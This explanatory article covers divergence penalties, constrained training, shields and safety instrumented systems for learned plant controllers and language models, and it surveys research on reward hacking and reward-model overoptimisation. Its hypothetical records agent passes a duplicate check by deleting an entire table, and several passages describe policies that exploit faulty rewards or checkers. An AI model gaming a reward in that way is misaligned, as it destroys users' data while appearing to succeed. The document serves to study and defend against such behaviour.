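# Divergence penalties, hard action limits and safety shields for learned controllers and language models

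## What the four safeguards are and where each acts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by scoring the results. Engineers have applied it to robots, board games and chemical reactors, and developers of large language models use it in the later stages of training. Programs trained this way sometimes score well in ways their designers never intended, so the people who deploy them add safeguards. A divergence penalty lowers the program's score when it strays from familiar behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the average of some unwanted quantity below a limit during training. A shield checks each action before it takes effect. A safety instrumented system shuts the equipment down using its own sensors and valves.

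The *state* is the situation the program faces at a given moment, an *action* is something it can do next, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less than early ones. Because "expected" means averaged over many runs, a policy that nearly always does very well can score higher than the alternatives even if it causes a rare disaster.

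*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives temperature and concentration as examples of a state in a chemical plant, and coolant flow or a valve position as examples of an action. In its toy reactor, increasing the coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten, and one time in ten a disturbance leaves it unchanged, so a policy has to work despite outcomes it cannot fully control.

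The *reference policy* is the trusted or familiar policy that designers measure departures from. In a plant, it can be the way operators have run the equipment so far, which a network can learn to imitate from the plant's logs. For a language model, it is normally the model before reinforcement learning.

### A pressure vessel and a records agent

For example, a learned controller might help run a reaction in a heated pressure vessel. It reads the pressure and temperature and sets targets for the heater and a vent valve. Ordinary control loops, together called the basic process control system, then move the equipment to those targets. Normal pressure is 8 bar and the operating limit is 9 bar. At 10 bar an automatic trip cuts the heat and vents the vessel, whatever the controller is doing. The reward rises with output, and the reaction goes faster when hot, so training pushes the controller's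 policy towards higher pressure.

The gap between 9 and 10 bar follows a distinction in *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Process control keeps a plant within its normal operating limits. Protection systems stop it from crossing its safe operating limits, where a hazard begins, and the two sets of limits must be far enough apart for these systems to act in time.

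The other example is a language-model agent that works on a company's records. Staff send it requests, and it acts through *tool calls*, which are structured commands to run a program, send a message or change data. It has one tool for querying records and another for deleting them. Its state is the text so far, which consists of the request and the results of any earlier queries. Its action is the next piece of text or tool call, and its reward in training is a score for completed requests. Suppose staff ask it to remove duplicate customer records, and the scoring program checks only that no duplicates remain. Deleting the whole table passes the check. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward the designers wrote down while doing badly on what they wanted.

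The vessel and the records go to different kinds of program for a practical reason. Nine government agencies, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which places predictive models close to the machinery and language models mostly in business networks. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

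### Four places to intervene

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides research on safe reinforcement learning into three groups: shaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. A divergence penalty belongs loosely with reward shaping, although it measures how unfamiliar an action is, not how dangerous it is. The safety instrumented system comes from outside this research. Process engineers developed it to protect plants from equipment faults and human mistakes, long before anyone proposed using a neural network to control a valve.

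A divergence penalty acts during training. The training program measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, multiplies that distance by a weight the designer chose, and subtracts the result from the reward. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of the two sets of probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, sum up the principle in their title and describe it as the approach developers take when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, so a vessel policy that vents far more than the operators ever did is penalized just as one that overheats is. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, at least for any action that the reference policy has some chance of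 taking. The penalty has no sensors of its own, and it normally stops applying when training ends, leaving only its effect on the finished policy.

Constrained reinforcement learning also acts in training, but it measures average cost. The designer defines a cost signal alongside the reward, such as one point for each minute the vessel spends above 9 bar or for each record the agent wrongly deletes. Training then looks for the most rewarding policy among those whose expected cost stays under a set limit. Many algorithms do this with a multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as a price on cost. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when cost is below it. If training succeeds, average cost stays within the limit even when the reward for exceeding it is larger, because the multiplier rises to offset that reward.

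The policy can still distribute the permitted cost in whatever way earns the most reward. A policy allowed an average of one minute a day above 9 bar could spend half an hour there once a month. Bloor and colleagues remark that average limits are typically inadequate for most engineering systems. The cost signal usually comes from the same simulator or logs as the reward, and no separate device monitors the policy after training.

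A shield is software that blocks, replaces or corrects a proposed action at run time, before the action reaches the vessel or the database. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either sits before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sits after the policy and replaces only unsafe choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields alongside action masks, which remove options from the policy's list, and recovery policies, which take over when the main policy is heading toward an unsafe state.

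A shield can enforce simple rules, such as a minimum level in a water tank, and rules that involve time. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A shield on the vessel has to refuse more heat even below 9 bar if the heat already in the vessel would push the pressure over that limit. It keeps the vessel in states from which some sequence of actions can still hold the pressure within the limit. The check doesn't use the reward, so no reward can outweigh it. Designers can also run the same shield during training without changing the reward. The shield's code is separate from the policy, but both commonly read the same sensors, in which case a pressure gauge stuck at 8 bar would give both a false reading.

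A safety instrumented system acts at run time on a physical reading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Safety Instrumented System* lists its parts as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements. In the vessel, these are a pressure transmitter, a small dedicated logic unit, and a heater breaker and vent valve. When the transmitter reads 10 bar, the logic unit cuts the heat and opens the vent. Neither the reward nor the learned controller's output feeds into that circuit. *Instrumented Protective System (IPS)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the wider family of such systems as "separate and independent". HSE lists sensors, wiring, logic, actuators and utilities among the things plants can keep separate so that a single fault does not disable two systems. A safety instrumented system can still fail when the plant needs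 it, so engineers rate each one by its probability of failure on demand.

HSE also describes interlocks, which are related to trips. A trip responds once the reading has crossed a set point, and as a rule it should not reset itself. An interlock prevents an operator or control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. A shield does something similar for a learned policy, but an interlock belongs to the protection system and has to meet that system's standards of independence.

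The records agent has no pressure reading to trigger a trip. The nearest equivalent is a control in the database itself, such as a user account without deletion rights, which applies whatever text the model produces.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it measures | Can a large enough reward outweigh it? | Does it share sensors or software with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty | Training | Distance from habit | Yes | Yes, it is part of the training program |
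| Constrained reinforcement learning | Training | Average cost | Not on average, though single runs can exceed the limit | Yes, cost and reward usually come from the same data |
| Shield | Run time, and often training | The next action and where it could lead | No | Separate code, commonly the same sensors |
| Safety instrumented system | Run time | A physical reading | No | No |

### A price and a limit

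A penalty is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The records agent's designers may never have thought about the payroll table, but if the model before reinforcement learning would almost never delete it, deleting it incurs a large penalty. Cohen and colleagues argue for the KL divergence on the grounds that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy remain very unlikely under the new one, as long as the divergence stays small. But the penalty is only subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

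A run-time limit is not part of that sum. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods which turn a cost limit into a penalty, as constrained training commonly does, cannot provably guarantee safety at any given moment, whereas shields can. The guarantee covers only what someone has specified and can measure. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot protect against anything relevant to safety that its model of the world leaves out. The vessel's trip will act on high pressure from any cause, including unforeseen ones, but it will not act if the reaction makes a toxic by-product at 8 bar. Likewise, a rule that forbids the records agent to delete anything does not stop it from overwriting every field with blanks.

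### Why operators want a controller they recognise

In a plant, keeping the controller close to the reference policy is useful apart from any danger it averts, because operators can anticipate what the controller will do next. They are responsible for running the unit safely, and on most sites they can switch an advanced controller off.

Operators do switch controllers off. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators*, by Ranjan and Kaisare, reports the common reasons from earlier work on model predictive control, a well-established method that uses a mathematical model of the process to plan its moves. Operators went back to running the process by hand when the controller's move differed from the one they would have made or when they did not understand it. A correct move can still look wrong to an operator, especially in plants that recycle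 a lot of heat and material, where one adjustment has effects in several places.

In *Switching off*, Boder, a control engineer, describes the same problem. Boder was asked to look at an idle optimiser on an oil refinery's catalytic cracker and found that the operators had gradually clamped most of the high and low limits on the controllers beneath it, until it had no room left to optimise. Other operators had missed the training, and some preferred to run the unit themselves. These are practitioners' accounts of predictive controllers, and they don't include figures for how often each problem occurs. Still, a neural network gives an operator less information than a predictive controller does, so it would be surprising if the problem were smaller there.

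Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), all researchers at Siemens, count unfamiliar behaviour among the main reasons people distrust policies trained on logged data. The policy in their paper, *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore takes an extra input between zero and one. At zero it imitates the old way of running the plant, and at one it maximises the estimated reward with no penalty for departing from it. Unusually, this lets the operator adjust the policy's distance from the reference after training has finished. They suggest that the operator start at zero, check that the familiar behaviour appears, and then raise the input in small steps, lowering it again as soon as something looks wrong. Their penalty is a squared distance between actions, not a KL divergence.

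Familiarity should also help when the controller fails. CISA and its partner agencies ask plants to keep failsafes that return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and they warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the process manually. If the controller has been holding the vessel near 8 bar in the usual way, an operator who takes over will at least find the plant in a state they have seen before.

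## How a divergence penalty sets the price of an action

Suppose the pressure vessel's records show that operators turned the heater to full power once in every 10,000 decisions, and training produces a controller that does so every other time. The KL divergence puts a number on that change. Write q(a) for the probability that the reference policy gives to action a in some state, and p(a) for its probability under the new policy. The divergence is

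KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. An action that has become twice as likely has a log-ratio of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has a log-ratio of −0.69. The divergence averages these ratios over what the new policy does. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For a policy that makes many decisions, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, average it again over the states that the new policy reaches.

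Training with a divergence penalty then looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(p‖q)

where β (beta), the penalty weight, is the amount of reward that one nat costs.

### The best policy under the penalty

This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, derives in a few lines. Moving a sliver of probability onto action a raises the expected reward in proportion to r(a), the reward for that action. It raises the penalty in proportion to β · (ln[p(a)/q(a)] + 1). At the best policy no such move can help, so the difference between the two must be the same for every action. It follows that ln[p(a)/q(a)] equals r(a)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

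p*(a) = q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A large β weakens the evidence, so the update is small. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

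Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, use this version to explain reward hacking:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

If two actions are equally likely under the reference policy, the reward alone determines which one the trained policy favors, so an error in the reward directly affects the policy. If one action is a tenth as likely as the other under the reference policy, its reward must be 2.3β higher for the trained policy to make them equally likely.

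The formula describes the result that training aims for, but real training only approximates it because nobody can list every reply a language model might give. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the usual program samples replies, combines each reply's reward score with the KL penalty, and adjusts the model a little at a time. In a plant, where one action affects many later ones, r(a) must also include future rewards and penalties.

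### Full heat at four prices

Return to the heater, with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and suppose that full power earns 1 more unit of reward than anything else the controller could do. The formula gives these results:

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of full heat | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
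| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 9.2 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a rare action the usual one. A policy that always chose full heat would have a divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. The penalty for that divergence is 1.84 units of reward at a β of 0.2, which is more than the reward for full heat, and 0.92 units at a β of 0.1. The probability of choosing full heat passes one half when β falls to about 0.11.

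Only the ratio of reward to β matters. If an engineer doubles the reward for output and leaves β unchanged, the penalty on every unusual action is halved relative to that reward, perhaps without the engineer meaning to do so. The calculation is the same whether the extra reward comes from real production or a faulty flow meter.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty keeps a policy varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a low penalty weight the best policy itself concentrates its probability. The heater example favours the second view in practice, because at a β of 0.05 every other setting keeps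 a nonzero probability, but their combined probability is about 1 in 50,000.

An action with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies zero by a finite number. Giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues count this among the main reasons to prefer KL to other distances. It applies less often than one might hope, since a language model normally gives some probability to every token, the short unit of text it produces at each step. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that whole sequences can still be extremely unlikely. The penalty for the records agent's command to delete the payroll table may therefore be very large, but it is finite. To make the probability exactly zero, a designer has to remove the option, for instance with an action mask.

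### Valve positions and other continuous settings

A valve can sit anywhere between closed and open, so its policy is a probability density, and an integral replaces the sum. Suppose the operators' settings in some state follow a bell curve centred on 50% open with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the new policy has the same spread around a different centre, the integral reduces to

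KL = shift² / (2 · variance)

Moving the centre from 50% to 56% costs 36/8, or 4.5 nats. A move of 2 points costs only 0.5.

The exact solution also applies here. If each extra percentage point of opening earns g units of reward, the best policy keeps the operators' spread and moves the centre by g · variance / β. With g at 0.15 and β at 0.1, the centre moves 6 points, which gains 0.9 units of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.45. The squared distance that Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler use in their adjustable policy is equivalent to this penalty with the same fixed spread in every state.

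The operators' consistency matters as much as the size of the shift. If they had held the valve to a standard deviation of 1 point, the same 6-point move would produce a divergence of 18 nats, and the best policy would move only 1.5 points. They might have held it steady because small movements are dangerous or because nobody had tried anything else, and the logs would look the same either way.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) fixed the average action of a reference policy at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance, then shrank the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and learning slowed or failed. Because only the spread had changed, anyone fitting a reference policy to plant logs has to check the spread as well as the average action.

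### What a small divergence guarantees

If the finished policy has a small divergence from the reference, no event can have changed its probability by much. Pinsker's inequality, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers, makes this precise. For any event E,

|p(E) − q(E)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

The event can be a single action or something that develops over a day, such as the pressure passing 9 bar, as long as the divergence covers the same period. A total divergence of 0.1 nat allows the event's probability to change by up to 22 percentage points, so something that happens half the time under the reference policy will happen between 28% and 72% of the time under the new one.

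A limit of 22 percentage points is too loose to be useful for an accident that should happen once in a million days. A tighter method considers only two outcomes, the event and its absence, and finds the largest probability of the event whose two-outcome divergence stays within the total. According to the textbook, this limit is always at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality, but it has to be solved for numerically. For a one-in-a-million event and 0.1 nat, it is about 1.2%. An accident that would happen once in 2,700 years under the operators' habits could then happen about four times a year. A policy can reach this limit by causing the event 1.2% of the time and otherwise behaving as the reference policy does when the event is absent.

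Rare events are this cheap because their rarity enters the cost only through a logarithm. Kwa and colleagues approximate the divergence of a policy that does something a small fraction α of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, as

KL ≈ α · ln(α / q)

The divergence from a lapse is multiplied by its frequency, α, so occasional lapses add little to the total unless they were extremely improbable under the original policy. Kwa and colleagues also found an example of such an improbable lapse when they searched for token strings that would score highly with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Their best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

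Limiting total variation distance, which measures the change in probability directly, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person. Those are the actions to worry about when the reward is faulty. A limit of 0.01 would also allow an action the trusted person never takes to occur 1% of the time, while any finite limit on KL divergence would rule it out.

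### Weights, targets and budgets

With a fixed β, the designer chooses the penalty per unit of divergence, and the total divergence depends on how much reward the model can gain by diverging. Cohen and colleagues had trouble with this in an experiment where a language model played a teacher and earned reward for cheerful replies from a simulated student. Once the model found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty became negligible compared with the reward. When they raised β enough to prevent that, the model never learned anything.

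Kwa and colleagues describe a common method in which developers set a target divergence and the training program adjusts β to stay near it. *ARES* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images and text, shows that maximising reward while keeping the divergence below a limit leads to the same penalised objective, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. The program keeps a running average of the divergence, raises β when the average is above the limit, and lowers it when the average is below. If the most rewarding policy is already within the limit, β falls to zero.

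No reward can outweigh a strict KL budget. If the heater decision has a strict budget of 0.1 nat, the probability of full heat can rise from 0.01% to at most about 2.3%, whether the reward advantage is 1 or 1,000. However, the policy can use all 0.1 nat on the most dangerous setting available. A running average can also overshoot the budget, so Cohen and colleagues built their network to take the budget as an input and never exceed it. They allowed 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens and approached that figure gradually during training.

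Whether a budget is tight depends on the period it covers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the penalty as β times the sum of the log-ratios at every step of an episode. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that when later steps count as much as early ones, as they do in language-model training, this is the same as penalising the divergence between whole sequences. A controller that acts once a minute with a divergence of 0.001 nat per decision accumulates 1.44 nats in a day, which is enough to raise the daily probability of an event from one in a million to about 13%.

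The policy can also spread its divergence unevenly. In the teacher experiment, the model used much of its budget in the first few replies to switch to a simple pattern of sending empty replies. Continuing that pattern then added very little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but empty replies were at least as frequent. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

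Some methods measure distance from the policy before the latest update, for a different reason. The program has collected its data with that earlier policy, so its estimates become unreliable if the new policy moves too far from it in one step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, includes such a term in addition to any penalty for leaving the original model. FKDPP, a learning algorithm for process control, also penalises change between successive policies.

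Penalising each update's divergence from the previous policy does not prevent drift. If the valve policy moves from 50% to 56% in twelve updates of half a percentage point, each update adds a penalty of 0.03 nats, and the twelve penalties total less than 0.4 nats. But the final policy diverges from the operators' original habits by 4.5 nats.

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, deliberately allows some drift. It periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training, because a fixed reference limits improvement as training goes on. It also applies the penalty only where the reward looks suspicious, which it judges by comparing each image's score with the scores from two other reward models. They report that penalising about a tenth of the images, those with the most doubtful rewards, was enough to prevent reward hacking. This makes sense for images, which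 other reward models can easily score. A plant would need a second measurement of whatever the reward might be getting wrong. Other researchers keep the reference fixed and change how they measure distance from it, using a chi-squared divergence or comparing occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each state.

### Learning from plant records

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), Durkin, Stolte and colleagues at Imperial College London and Shell rule out running half-trained controllers on real plant equipment because it would be unsafe and expensive. They also doubt that simulators are a good substitute, because accurate ones are expensive to build, slow to run and unavailable for most processes. They prefer offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely from historical records.

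In this setting the penalty also guards against errors in the learner's reward estimates. The training program fits a function that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state, but it can check those estimates only for actions that appear in the records. Some of the other estimates will be too high, and a program that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick those actions. If the vessel's logs contain almost no full-power heating, the function might greatly overestimate its reward, and there would be too little data to correct the error. Behaviour-regularised methods therefore keep the policy close to whatever produced the records.

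Implicit Q-learning, one of the leading methods, uses the exponential formula almost directly. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is how much better the action was than usual for that state. The policy copies all the recorded actions about equally when β is large, and mainly the best ones when β is small.

In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) test a different design on starting up a reactor and switching a paper machine from one product to another. Both jobs have traditionally depended on experienced operators, many of whom are now retiring. HOFLON first learns from the records to estimate the reward that will follow each action. It also learns what the records look like by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each combination of state and action and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction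 error is small for familiar combinations and large for strange ones, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity.

At each control step, HOFLON searches for the action that maximises

estimated future reward − λ₁ · reconstruction error − λ₂ · (change from the last action)²

The weight λ₁ plays the same role as β, and λ₂ discourages abrupt movements that wear out equipment. Unlike most divergence penalties, this one still applies while the controller is running, and engineers can change λ₁ without retraining anything. The KL penalty is infinite for an action that never appears in the records, but a reconstruction error is always finite, so a high enough estimate of future reward can outweigh it.

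The reactor is a simulated one-cubic-metre tank in which a heat-producing reaction turns a monomer into a polymer. The controller sets the temperature of a cooling jacket and the feed of a chemical that starts the reaction. It has to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kilograms per cubic metre while holding the temperature near 350 kelvin, despite a risk of thermal runaway. For training data, Durkin and colleagues simulated 100 start-ups of 100 hours each, with a decision every half hour. Conventional proportional-integral controllers, which respond to the present error and its accumulated total, ran these start-ups with randomly chosen settings.

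The paper machine, also simulated, has to switch from making a sheet of 64 grams per square metre with 7% ash to one of 102 grams with 17% ash, while keeping moisture at 9%. The controller adjusts the flows of pulp and filler, the steam pressure and the machine speed. The records came from another 100 simulated runs under conventional control.

Durkin and colleagues then ran HOFLON and implicit Q-learning through 100 new episodes of each task. On the reactor, HOFLON followed the concentration and temperature targets most closely and earned the most reward, while implicit Q-learning did worse than the controllers it had learned from. On the paper machine, HOFLON earned substantially more reward than both implicit Q-learning and the original controllers. It controlled ash and moisture better but made larger errors in sheet weight. In both tasks, its average reward exceeded that of the best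 recorded run.

That is good evidence that a controller can improve on its records while staying close to them. It is weaker evidence about human expertise, because the records contain no runs by human operators, and the reactor's conventional controllers had their settings randomly scaled to between 30% and 100% of a base value, which made many of them sluggish. The test episodes also used the same starting conditions and measurement noise as the training runs, so they don't show how HOFLON would handle a blocked cooling line or a failed sensor.

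The only hard limits in HOFLON's calculation are the actuators' ranges. The reactor's temperature affects the choice of action through the estimated reward, and a start-up that drifts towards runaway scores poorly. Durkin and colleagues say that their penalty reduces the risk of exploiting errors in the reward estimate but does not remove it. They chose the weights separately for each process, setting λ₁ to 0.08 for the reactor and 0.45 for the paper machine. They found this difficult because the terms have different scales and interact through the plant. A higher λ₁ suppresses actions whose reward is overestimated, but it can also suppress unfamiliar actions that would have done better than the recorded ones.

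## What the penalty has done in language-model training

Training a language model with a divergence penalty involves two copies of the model. One copy changes with every update, and the other, the reference policy, stays frozen. The changing copy generates an answer, and the training program computes the probability each copy gives to every token in it. The program then sums the log-ratios of those probabilities over the answer to estimate the divergence.

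A reward model or a checking program scores the answer as a whole, so the score arrives only at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token. *Logic-RL* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the reward for token t is

(score of the whole answer, if t is the last token) − β · ln[p(t) / q(t)]

Suppose training has raised the probability that the records agent starts a deletion command from 0.3% to 60%. The log-ratio for that token is ln(200), or 5.3. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.26, which is less than the reward of 1 for passing the duplicate check. The rest of the command adds little to the penalty, because the frozen copy also gives those tokens a high probability once a deletion has begun.

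Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of subtracting it from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the estimate of the penalty for each sample as u − ln u − 1, where u is q/p. This estimate is never negative and varies less between samples than the plain log-ratio.

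The substitution weakens the penalty on rare actions. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, when the samples come from the current policy, GRPO's penalty pushes the model in the same direction as KL(q‖p), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Under the ordinary penalty, the push against a token grows without limit as its log-ratio rises. Under GRPO's version the push is 1 − u, which never exceeds 1, so a token that has become a thousand times as likely is pushed back barely harder than one that has become ten times as likely. In the heater example, a β of 0.2 held full heat to 1.5% of decisions, but with the divergence swapped, the same β would let it reach 80%.

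Either way, the penalty applies only during training. If an unusual request leads the deployed records agent to do something the reference model almost never would, nothing measures the departure or warns anyone of it.

### A gold reward model and its imitations

For tasks with no automatic check, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained hard against one. Collecting human judgements throughout would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained a language model to score well with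 a proxy and tracked its gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The formula puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1, and the whole gain has gone by the time the divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. A larger policy did not reach its peak much sooner, which suggests that the turning point depends mainly on the reward model.

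Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all of these runs. When they did vary it, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't change the gold score. The policy only settled earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as it would have if training had stopped sooner. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so an amount of divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

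*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a curve of the same shape in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the formula to it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how large a divergence budget a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The useful budget grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers, which are simpler than a full training run.

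### Why recent recipes leave the penalty out

Much of today's training uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. Several widely used recipes for this kind of training have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, makes the same observation about GRPO and adds that the frozen copy does not justify the computation it requires.

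*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO, gives a more principled reason for setting the penalty weight β to zero. A reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, so a policy has to stay near them. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution is equally accurate for any answer, so the penalty isn't needed. Removing it also saves memory and may improve results.

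*UloRL* (2025) also drops the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's penalty-free objective by default. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without the penalty and Kimi K2 among those that kept it. *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) describes current training as often having "little or no KL term". This evidence covers only published recipes, and *DAPO* says that developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of theirs.

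The policy diverges even with the penalty, but that is a weak reason to drop the penalty. It could equally mean that β was too small or that GRPO's version penalizes large changes too weakly. The argument from exact checking is better, but it applies only to errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. A checking program can also be wrong from the start, like the one that checks only for duplicates and passes an empty table.

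Two recent papers examine training against a faulty checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated this training and varied the initial share of hacked answers. Correctness improved along with the reward when the share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built tasks where the true reward of every answer is known exactly, then degraded the checker in seven ways. In every replication, training with one checker that accepted answers too readily led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

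Training methods without a KL penalty still restrict each update. In DAPO, once a token's probability has risen 28% above its value in the policy that generated the data, raising it further does not improve the training objective in that round. Small changes still add up over many rounds, as they did for the valve policy. Thirty-five successive increases of 28% would raise a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to more than one half.

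Developers who keep the penalty often want to preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for materials chemistry, uses the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and exploitative outputs. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a model that helps with peer review, sets the penalty's weight at 0.1 to guard against over-optimisation. Mistral instead added a reward of 0.1 for keeping to one language, after its model mixed English, Chinese and Russian in one answer in early experiments. Developers can add a reward like this only after they notice the problem, but a penalty doesn't require them to notice it first.

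Another reason to use a penalty is to keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from the policy that had just generated the data, so the result doesn't show that a permanent reference is necessary.

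### Turning the penalty on and off

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether the penalty prevents reward hacking. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. In some runs a rule checked the final answer, and in others a small language model, given the correct solution, graded the answer from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems, measured against the true answers.

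| Source of the reward | Parameters in the policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

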